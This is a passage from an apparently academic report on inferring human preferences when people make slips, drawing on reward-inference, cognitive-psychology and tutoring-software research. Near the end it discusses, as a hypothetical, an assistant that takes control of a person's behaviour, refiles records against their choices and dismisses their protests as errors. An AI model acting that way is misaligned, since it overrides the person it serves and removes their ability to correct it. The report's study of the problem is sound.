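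The habit prior predicts that the log odds of old versus new responses will fall linearly as the cost rises, while the mixture predicts that they will level off. With the numbers in the table, 50 trials at a cost of 2 would produce about 8 old responses under the habit prior and 28 under the mixture, though real slip rates would probably be lower and require more trials. If people slipped less only when they knew the stakes early, that would point to general caution, and the right model would be a mixture with stakes in the context. The test needs at least three keys so that experimenters can tell habitual responses from guesses.

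### Inferring what people expect their controls to do

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine study a problem close to mode errors. They assume that people choose sensibly given what they expect each action to do, but that those expectations are wrong. Their method first finds the expectations that best explain a person's actions in tasks with known rewards. It then keeps those expectations fixed and uses them to infer the reward in new tasks.

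The first stage needs several tasks because, with only one, the learner could explain every action by assuming the person expected it to lead straight to the goal. That explanation fails if the person presses the same key while heading for different goals.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who moved around a 7-by-7 grid with scrambled controls. A standard reward learner failed to learn what the users wanted when it assumed that they understood the controls, but it learned accurate rewards once it had their inferred expectations. A method that tried to learn the rewards and expectations together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

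This test of reward inference used a user whose controls were scrambled in the same way everywhere. That user's errors were mistakes rather than slips, because they came from a fixed false belief about the controls. The researchers also simulated a user whose "left" key moved down in the top half of the grid and right in the bottom half. This is closer to a mode error, because the key's effect depends on the situation. The method was worse at recovering this user's expectations, and the researchers did not test whether it could infer the user's rewards.

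They also tried having the learner assume that another action could have produced the result the user expected at that moment. This sometimes helped when the scrambling was the same everywhere. For mode errors, it could rule out what the user actually expected. A user who pushes the joystick in wrist mode expects the hand to move forward, but no single action can move it forward until the user changes the mode.

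Twelve people then played the spacecraft game Lunar Lander. The method inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. It used this inference to translate their key presses into actions that would have the effect they seemed to expect. With this help, they landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. These results suggest the inferred expectations were roughly right, although nobody could check them directly.

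Adapting the method to mode errors may be easier than the grid results suggest. The device's manual describes what each key does in every mode, so the learner can take the user's expectations from it and only has to estimate how often, and in what circumstances, the user has the wrong mode in mind. Unlike the expectations in the 2018 method, the user's belief about the mode would have to change from moment to moment.

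### Slips in models of human observers

People often work out what someone wants despite the person's errors. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) models how they might do this. The agent in the model can err by temporarily confusing its goal with a similar one, planning only a few steps ahead, or doing something other than what it planned. An observer who assumes this model can infer the agent's goal by Bayes' rule.

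In the first experiment, 18 people watched an agent walk through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In one video, the agent uses its key on a door that leads towards the red gem, then finds a second locked door and has no key left. As soon as the first door opened, people were confident that the agent wanted the red gem, though they could see that it would never get there. The full model made the same inference. A Boltzmann model instead lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow one, which the agent could reach without a key. Across all the videos, the full model's judgements had a correlation of 0.87 with people's average judgements.

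In the second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it spelled "paer", they concluded that it wanted "pear". The Boltzmann model rated words such as "reap", which took fewer moves to reach from "paer", as more likely. The full model allowed for the possibility that the agent had scrambled the letters of its goal, so it also inferred "pear". Overall, its inferences correlated with people's at 0.86. This example supports specifying what an error produces, because a model that treats errors as unstructured noise cannot use the fact that "paer" is a likely misspelling of "pear".

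The treatment of slips was simpler. With a small fixed probability, the agent takes an action other than the planned one. The model made all the other available actions equally likely, even though some of the block videos showed the agent picking up the block next to the one it wanted, which resembles a description error. On the videos with slips, simpler models matched people slightly better than the full model. A confusion table that favoured neighbouring blocks might improve the fit, but the experiments did not include one.

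The high correlations show only that the model's inferences resemble people's on videos the researchers designed, with goals they chose for the agent. When the researchers asked some participants afterwards whether the agent had gone wrong, most noticed that it had, but they correctly identified slips of action only 20 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that people can infer a goal without consciously recognising the error. If so, people's labels for slips in demonstrations may not be reliable training data.

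### Simulating slips for training and testing

A simulator can produce demonstrations in which the intended action is known at every step. Typoist, a phone-typing simulator developed by Shi and colleagues, already has much of the mixture's structure. Both the rate and the outcome of its errors depend on what the typist is doing.

| Error | When it becomes more likely | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
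| Inaccurate touch | The finger moves faster | Usually a neighbouring key |
| Double tap | The finger moves faster | The same letter twice |
| Swapped keystrokes | The finger moves faster | Two letters in the wrong order |
| Forgotten keystroke | More time has passed since the typist last checked the text | A missing letter |

The simulated typist also chooses how often to look at the text, trading speed against accuracy, so a typist that gives more weight to accuracy can make fewer errors.

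After the researchers fitted Typoist to different groups, it reproduced some error rates well. Older adults left out 10.8 per cent of letters, and the simulator left out 10.1 per cent. But older adults also added unwanted characters at a rate of 4.6 per cent, compared with only 0.5 per cent for the simulator. Typoist doesn't simulate capture errors or mode errors, such as typing with Caps Lock on, though Shi and colleagues mention mode errors. It also takes the intended text as input, so to test a reward learner with it, someone would have to hide that text and have the learner infer it.

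*HelpMeOut* covers more kinds of slip. Its 20,000 simulated household episodes include 12,000 with errors, each paired with a correct version of the same task. The errors fall into nine categories, including captures and substitutions of objects or tools. Each part of a task has an activation level, which falls by a fifth from one part to the next and also varies at random. If the level is below a threshold, the simulated person leaves that part out. Otherwise the person has a 12 per cent chance of making another kind of error, which depends on the task. The researchers chose these settings to match error rates in clinical studies of people with strokes, brain injuries or dementia.

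Trained monitors, rule-based systems and leading language models all performed poorly when tested on spotting the errors as they happened, and often missed the point at which the task went wrong. The systems were given the name of the task, so they had an easier job than a reward learner, which has to detect slips while also working out the goal. The benchmark is also limited as a test for reward learners because the 12 per cent rate does not change with habit or hurry.

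In *How to Correctly Make Mistakes*, Loginova and Keller (2026) insert errors into videos of everyday tasks such as making coffee or fitting a bicycle wheel. Their system divides each task into three phases of equal effort and makes errors most likely in the middle one. The mix of errors also changes, with omitted steps rising from 10 per cent of errors at the start to 25 per cent at the end. A language model rewrites the instructions to include the chosen errors, a second check repairs inconsistencies, and a video generator produces the new footage. Across 50 videos, the system inserted 102 errors and 27 corrections.

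Five raters judged 89 per cent of the inserted errors to be real errors rather than harmless variations, compared with 55 per cent when the same language model invented errors freely. The planned errors broke the logic of the whole task in 6 per cent of cases, and the free ones in 25 per cent. The scores for human plausibility were closer, at 3.4 out of 5 for planned errors and 3.1 for free ones, and three of four existing video collections scored about 3.7. The planned version also had the extra round of checking and repair, so the plan may not explain all of the improvement. Loginova and Keller based the timing of errors on psychological research but set the rates by hand.

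Simulated slips can show whether a learner works when its assumptions are correct. They are a weaker test of whether those assumptions describe people, especially if the learner and the simulator use the same model of slips. For example, if both assume that stakes have no effect on capture errors, the learner will do well even if stakes do affect people's capture errors. A fairer test would train a learner on one simulator and try it on another, or on recordings of real people. The think-aloud recordings in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* could be a starting point, but they use a single label, execution errors, for capture, mode and description errors, so someone would first have to sort them.

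## What can separate a slip from a preference

The mixture model gave odds of about 200 to 1 that the clerk wants folder B, but only because the learner already knew how often habit takes over. A learner usually has to estimate that rate from the same records it uses to infer the preference, and records from a single setting are not enough to determine both.

### Many explanations for one record

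Let c be the capture rate and q the chance that the clerk uses folder A when acting on purpose. The share of records in A is c + (1 − c)q. If the clerk puts 60 per cent of a very long run of records in A, every pair of c and q that gives 0.6 fits the run perfectly. In the table, βΔQ is the rationality coefficient times the difference in value between the two folders.

| Capture rate | Chance of using A on purpose | What the clerk wants |
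| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 60% | A, slightly (βΔQ = 0.41) |
| 20% | 50% | Neither folder more than the other |
| 55% | 12% | B, fairly strongly (βΔQ = 2) |
| 60% | 0% | B, so strongly that only habit leads to A |

More records would measure the 60 per cent more precisely, but they would not favour one row over another.

The learner needs only a rough estimate of the capture rate to infer which folder the clerk wants, since any rate above 20 per cent implies that the clerk wants B. Inferring how strongly the clerk prefers B requires a more precise estimate. A capture rate of 50 per cent implies a βΔQ of 1.4, and a rate of 58 per cent implies 3.0, so a small error in the rate can double the inferred strength of the preference.

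### Taking away the habit's cue

Suppose the clerk spends a morning at another desk, where nothing sets off the old habit, and files nine of ten records in B. A clerk who wants B, with a βΔQ of 2, would use it 88 per cent of the time there. A clerk with a weak liking for A would use B only 40 per cent of the time. The odds in favour of the slip explanation are therefore

(0.88⁹ × 0.12) / (0.40⁹ × 0.60) ≈ 240 to 1

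Records from the old desk alone could not have done this, however many there were. The popcorn experiment relied on the same kind of comparison, between a cinema and a meeting room.

The clerk may be more careful at an unfamiliar desk, but that doesn't support the explanation that the clerk likes A. A clerk who liked A would use it more often when being careful, not less.

The calculation assumes that the clerk wants the same thing at both desks. Suppose the learner also considers a clerk who slightly prefers A at the old desk and clearly prefers B at the new one. This hypothesis predicts 60 per cent in A at the old desk and 12 per cent at the new one, exactly as the slip explanation does, so the clerk's choices at these desks can't change the odds between the two explanations. A clerk could have these preferences if, for example, a colleague collects records from folder A at the old desk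 but not at the new one.

A better test changes the cue without changing the clerk's reasons for choosing. If the habit is to reach for the left-hand tray, someone could swap the trays at the old desk. The slips would then land in B, while a clerk who wanted A would reach for A in its new position. The test still assumes that the clerk cares about the folder and not about its position.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

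Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person's behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and so contains all the person's biases and slips. They show that even a learner who knows what the person would do in every situation cannot rule out any reward function, because each one fits if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces the same behaviour.

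The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By this measure, three absurd explanations are among the simplest.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The clerk wants nothing | Always does what the clerk does | Zero everywhere |
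| The clerk wants every action just as it happened | Always picks the best action | 1 for whatever the clerk does, 0 for anything else |
| The clerk hates every action and fails every time | Always picks the worst action | −1 for whatever the clerk does, 0 for anything else |

Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The three explanations in the table add only a few lines to that description. A realistic explanation has to add much more, such as which habits the clerk has and how strong each is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but do not prove it. They prove that reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't distinguish a sensible reward function from its exact opposite. Both proofs assume a programming language that can express a few basic operations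 briefly.

This result also applies to the morning at the other desk, because a clerk who wants every action just as it happened fits the records from both desks. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the paper, compares the problem with two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data can change the odds between the theories, but this has no practical importance because either one can be used to make predictions. The choice between explanations matters a great deal for an assistant, which would move a record to B under one explanation and leave it in A under another.

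Still, the theorem covers only learners that rely solely on behaviour and simplicity. People constantly judge what others want and when they have made a mistake, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like.

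The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion by considering what reward inference is for. His "easy goal inference problem" is to find a reasonable account of what a person wants, given a complete table of what they would do after any sequence of observations. He considers it wide open. The table is enough to imitate the person, but to do better than the person, a system also needs an error model, which Christiano calls "the main affair", to identify which parts of the behaviour are errors. Predicting behaviour more accurately does not supply that model.

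Christiano doubts that a model of all human imperfections would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour, or that there is a clear answer to what a perfect version of a person would do. Slips are probably the easiest part of his problem. Whether the clerk meant to use folder A depends only on what the clerk intended at the time, while judging whether someone saves too little for retirement requires a contested standard of rationality. Christiano also accepts that simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains, and filing is a very narrow domain.

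### What psychology contributes

Findings about slips can rule out some of the explanations that fit a record. For example, 60 per cent of the records would also be in A if the clerk strongly wanted A (βΔQ = 2) but slipped into using B 32 per cent of the time. Research on capture errors makes this explanation very unlikely, because habit favours the more practised action and the clerk used A for years.

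The psychological evidence also makes it hard to believe that the clerk never makes capture errors after years of practice. It doesn't show how often the clerk slips, because people vary so widely.

These constraints come from data about other people, not about this clerk. Researchers could count the slips in the remapping experiment because they had told participants which key was right. A learner that applies the findings to the clerk assumes that the clerk resembles those participants and has not simply come to like folder A. The filing records cannot confirm either assumption. Calling an action a slip also makes the normative assumption that the clerk's intention, rather than habit, is the guide to what the clerk wants.

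### Slips in tutoring software

When a student gets a sum wrong, tutoring software has to infer whether the student can't do such sums or can do them and slipped. Designers of this software have spent years on models in which the slip rate depends on context.

The standard model, Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, has four parameters for each skill. K is the probability that the student knows the skill at the start, and T is the probability of learning it at each attempt. The guess rate G is the probability of a right answer from a student who doesn't know the skill. The slip rate S is the probability of a wrong answer from one who does. If the software gives a probability of L that the student knows the skill, then after a wrong answer it updates this to

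P(known | wrong) = L × S / (L × S + (1 − L)(1 − G))

With L at 80 per cent, S at 10 per cent and G at 20 per cent, the result is 33 per cent, which is also the probability that the wrong answer was a slip. Tutoring researchers use "slip" broadly to cover typing errors and lapses of attention, but also errors by students who only half understand the skill, which count as mistakes in this report.

Estimating these parameters raises the clerk's problem again. In *Identifiability*, Beck and Chang (2007) gave three sets of parameters, all with T = 0.10 and S = 0.05, that predict the same rate of right answers at every stage of practice.

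| Known at the start (K) | Guess rate (G) | Right answers on the first attempt | (1 − S − G)(1 − K) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 56% | 0% | 53% | 0.42 |
| 36% | 30% | 53% | 0.42 |
| 1% | 53% | 53% | 0.42 |

The last column explains the match. The predicted share of right answers on attempt n is

(1 − S) − (1 − S − G)(1 − K)(1 − T)ⁿ⁻¹

so K and G affect it only through that product. But the choice matters to the student. By Beck and Chang's count, software using the first set would expect students to need 24 attempts to master the skill, and software using the last would expect 32.

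Their remedy was to build in beliefs about which values are plausible. They tested this on records from 360 children reading aloud to a program, treating each of 3,532 words as a skill. Without those beliefs, the fitted model implied that a child needed 22,313 attempts to learn the word "twist". With them, it implied 15. Yet the two models predicted new answers almost equally well, scoring 0.614 and 0.620 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, so predictive accuracy would hardly have shown that the first model's estimate was absurd.

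Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, showed that Beck and Chang had misdiagnosed the problem and that the model's parameters are identifiable under mild conditions. The order of the answers contains information that the average success rate leaves out. Under the first set of parameters in the table, nobody guesses correctly and slips are rare, so only 2.7 per cent of students would get the first answer right and the second wrong, compared with 22.5 per cent under the last set.

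This solution does not work for the clerk, at least if each filing is independent of the last, because the order of the records then contains no information. It might help with mode errors, which tend to come in runs. Doroudi and Brunskill also found that if students learn in a way the model does not allow for, the best-fitting parameters can contradict what they are meant to represent, so an identifiable model can still give a wrong answer.

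### Labelling slips from later answers

In 2008, Ryan Baker, Albert Corbett and Vincent Aleven replaced the fixed slip rate with one that varies from answer to answer. *Knowledge Inference*, a set of University of Pennsylvania lecture slides, describes their method. The software first estimates whether each wrong answer in old records was a slip by checking the student's next two answers on the same skill. If both are right, the student probably knew the skill all along.

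We can calculate the probabilities with Bayes' rule. In this invented example, the student has a 50 per cent chance of knowing the skill before the software looks ahead, S and T are each 10 per cent, and G is 20 per cent.

| Next two answers | Chance if the skill is known | Chance if it is not | Probability that the error was a slip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, right | 81% | 5% | 94% |
| Right, wrong | 9% | 15% | 38% |
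| Wrong, right | 9% | 22% | 29% |
| Wrong, wrong | 1% | 58% | 2% |

The next two answers aren't available during live tutoring, so the researchers trained a second model to predict these labels from data the software already has, such as how quickly the student answered and how often they had asked for help. The predicted slip probability then replaces S in the knowledge-tracing formula.

San Pedro, Baker and Rodrigo, in *Detecting Carelessness through Contextual Estimation of Slip Probabilities among Students*, tested how well such predictions carry over. They trained two slip detectors on data from 126 high-school students in the Philippines, who each used one of two versions of a scatterplot tutor. The detectors' predictions correlated with the labels at 0.39 to 0.48 within the Philippine data and at 0.49 to 0.61 on data from American middle schools. The detectors gave errors a higher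 slip probability when they followed at least two right answers on the same step and skill. These results are good evidence that the pattern is not limited to one school or one version of the software. But the labels come from the knowledge-tracing model itself, so the correlations measure agreement with that model, not with what students meant to do.

According to the University of Pennsylvania slides, a variable slip rate gave much better predictions than a fixed rate in tutors for middle-school mathematics, algebra and geometry, but much worse ones in a genetics tutor and in ASSISTments, another tutoring system. Overall, according to the slides, such methods do not improve predictions of answers within the tutor.

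Slip estimates have been more useful for predicting later outcomes. *Contextual Slip and Prediction of Student Performance* (Baker and colleagues, 2010) found that a student's slips in the tutor helped predict their score on a later paper test, even after accounting for the tutor's estimate of the student's knowledge. The slides report that, among students with equal estimated knowledge, those who slipped more were less likely to attend college several years later. Carelessness could explain this, but so could shallow learning, in which a student's method works on some problems and fails on others. Such a student's errors would look like slips but would be mistakes.

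### Two measures that disagree

In 2018, Agarwal, Babel and Baker tried to improve the estimates in *Contextual Derivation of Stable BKT parameters for Analyzing Content Efficacy*. They went back to fixed guess and slip rates but used the labels to choose them. Their method fits the parameters, labels probable slips and guesses, recalculates the rates from the labels, and repeats until the values stop changing. On simulated students, it recovered the true rates to within 1 per cent, even from arbitrary starting values. On answers from 1,032 students in India, the values also stabilised, with almost no loss of accuracy. But nobody knows the true slip rates of real students, and a procedure can settle on a wrong value.

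Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Carelessness Detection using Performance Factor Analysis*, compared two measures of carelessness on the same records from 181 middle-school students who played a game about decimals. The established measure used the student's next two answers. The new one started with a prediction based on the student's past successes and failures, then used 17 features, such as the time taken, to account for errors that the student's knowledge did not explain.

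The two measures gave nearly the same average probability of carelessness for the 4,880 errors they could compare, about 0.47. But students rated more careless by one measure tended to be rated less careless by the other, with a correlation of −0.21. Students rated careless by the established measure did better on the later test than others with the same estimated knowledge, while those rated careless by the new measure did worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is because the measures define carelessness differently. The established one mostly finds it in students who know the skill, while the new one can also find it in students who don't. They could not say which is correct, because there is no easy way to tell which errors were careless. Observers have not been able to identify careless errors confidently from screen replays or in the classroom.

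All this happened in a much easier setting than reward inference, because a tutor has the right answer and only has to explain why the student missed it. Nobody has told the clerk's assistant which folder is right. If the assistant assumed B was right, it would label a record in A as a probable slip whenever the next two went into B. The same procedure would run just as smoothly if it assumed A was right, with the folders' roles reversed.

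### Asking, and watching more closely

An assistant that can't look up the right answer could ask the clerk. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking students an open question right after an error, but warn that people may give answers that make them look good. Suppose a clerk who slipped admits it nine times in ten, and a clerk who wanted A falsely claims a slip two times in ten, perhaps because the manager prefers B. One admission then multiplies the odds of a slip by 4.5, about as much as two records in B at the new desk. Ten admissions provide much less than ten times as much evidence, measured in log odds, because a clerk who misleads the assistant once has the same reason to do so again.

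Armstrong and Mindermann are sceptical of people's judgements of themselves. They cite research in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their values, and an experiment in which some people, after hearing an argument, changed their minds about which choice was rational. "Did you mean to put this in A?" is a much narrower question, and the clerk can probably answer it reliably if asked immediately. But a clerk who never noticed the slip may invent a reason for it.

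A question before the action is different because it works as a reminder. The assistant could ask "Which folder is this for?" before a random half of the records. If the clerk uses A less often on those records than on the rest, forgetfulness or habit is a likely cause of the choice of A. The wording has to be neutral, or the clerk may take the question as a hint.

Repeating the task slowly can also separate a capture error from a preference. With more time, a clerk who likes A should choose it more consistently, while a clerk who wants B should move towards B, as people in the remapping experiment moved to the new key. Slow repetition is less useful for errors that don't come from hurry, like the missed turning, and may not help with mode errors. Other signs, such as undoing an action, correcting it halfway or slowing down just afterwards, require no extra work from the person.

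How a person reached a decision may show more than the decision itself. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand at poker and decides to call. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confident play that he has the better hand. These opposite rewards lead to the same action, but knowing whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner would show which one she has. Similarly, a clerk who read the label on the folder before using A probably meant to use it. Even this evidence needs interpretation, because a person can look at a label without taking it in.

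A log of a device's mode and raw input can show that an action would have been right in another mode, but not what the person believed. That is why the Strasbourg investigators could be almost certain of the autopilot's mode but unsure whether the crew had made a mode error.

### Raising the stakes

Changing how much each choice matters could also help distinguish a slip from a preference, provided the change magnifies what the clerk already cares about. A bonus for using B would give the clerk a new reason to use B and reveal little about the old ones. But if each folder choice applied to a batch of records instead of one, it would matter more whichever folder the clerk wanted. In the table, the capture rate stays at 55 per cent.

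| Stakes | Share in A if the clerk slightly prefers A | Share in A if the clerk wants B but slips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 60% | 60% |
| Doubled | 69% | 56% |
| Four times as high | 84% | 55% |

If the clerk put 11 of 20 batches in A at the highest stakes, the odds would be about 94 to 1 in favour of the slip explanation. If higher stakes also made the clerk more careful, slips would become rarer and the two predictions would move further apart. The test would fail if the clerk preferred A for a reason unrelated to the records, such as A being the nearer folder. Filing a batch takes no more steps than filing one record, so such a preference would not grow with the stakes.

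### Letting a language model judge

A language model could review a recording of someone using a computer and use its broad general knowledge to judge which steps were slips. For example, someone who selects and deletes a whole manuscript while halfway through inserting a word has almost certainly made an error, and a model trained on human writing may well recognise that.

Such a judgement, though, relies on shared assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, which the model has learned from other people's writing, so it adds no new evidence about the person. It should therefore work best for people with ordinary goals and worst for the clerk who has an unusual reason to use A. Leading language models also did poorly on *HelpMeOut*, which is a reason for caution. Recorded computer use might be easier to judge, because the model can look at what happened after each step, but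 this would need testing against recordings in which people had said what they meant to do.

### Habits that people endorse

People form many habits on purpose and are glad to have them, so the clerk's habit may be more than a source of error. The clerk may have grown used to folder A and now like having everything in one place. If so, an assistant that treats the habit as a malfunction and moves each record to B would be overriding the clerk's preference.

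Armstrong and Mindermann come close to this objection in an appendix. They show that a system that maximises its estimate of an imperfect person's reward can gain by taking control of that person's behaviour, even if only to make them pursue the same reward more efficiently. They add that their mathematics does not yet capture ideas such as self-determination. In the clerk's case, an assistant that was certain about B would gain by refiling every record, and might dismiss the clerk's protests as further errors.

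The definition of a slip answers part of the objection, because it applies to single actions rather than whole habits. James's absent-minded diners presumably approved of undressing at bedtime, but they did not want to end up in bed when dinner was waiting. Likewise, the clerk can be happy with the habit and still want this particular record in B.

A harder case is a clerk who knows about the misfiled records and accepts them in order to work quickly. Each misfiling is still a slip, and the clerk may be pleased if someone moves the record to the right place. But the clerk would not want an assistant that interrupted every filing with a reminder. A reward function that scored only where the records end up would not capture that preference, because it would leave out the effort of paying attention.

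Asking people whether they endorse a habit does not fully establish whether it is a preference either, because they may infer what they want from what they keep doing. A clerk who says "I like them in A" may have inferred this from years of putting them there. But if the clerk still says so after thinking it over, an assistant has little basis for insisting on B.

Whether the assistant should ask before moving a record then depends largely on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the assistant is 90 per cent sure that a record in A was a slip, and a misfiled record is a loss of 1 unit to the clerk. If wrongly moving a record is also a loss of 1 unit, moving it without asking has an expected loss of 0.1, so asking is better only if a question bothers the clerk less than that. If the clerk minds being overruled five times as much as having a record misfiled, the threshold rises to 0.5.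 One reader of Christiano's post suggested going further by protecting people's ability to choose whenever their preference is unclear, even if this predictably satisfies their preferences less well. A less demanding compromise is to move the record, show the clerk the change and make it easy to reverse. Each reversal would be evidence that the clerk had wanted A.
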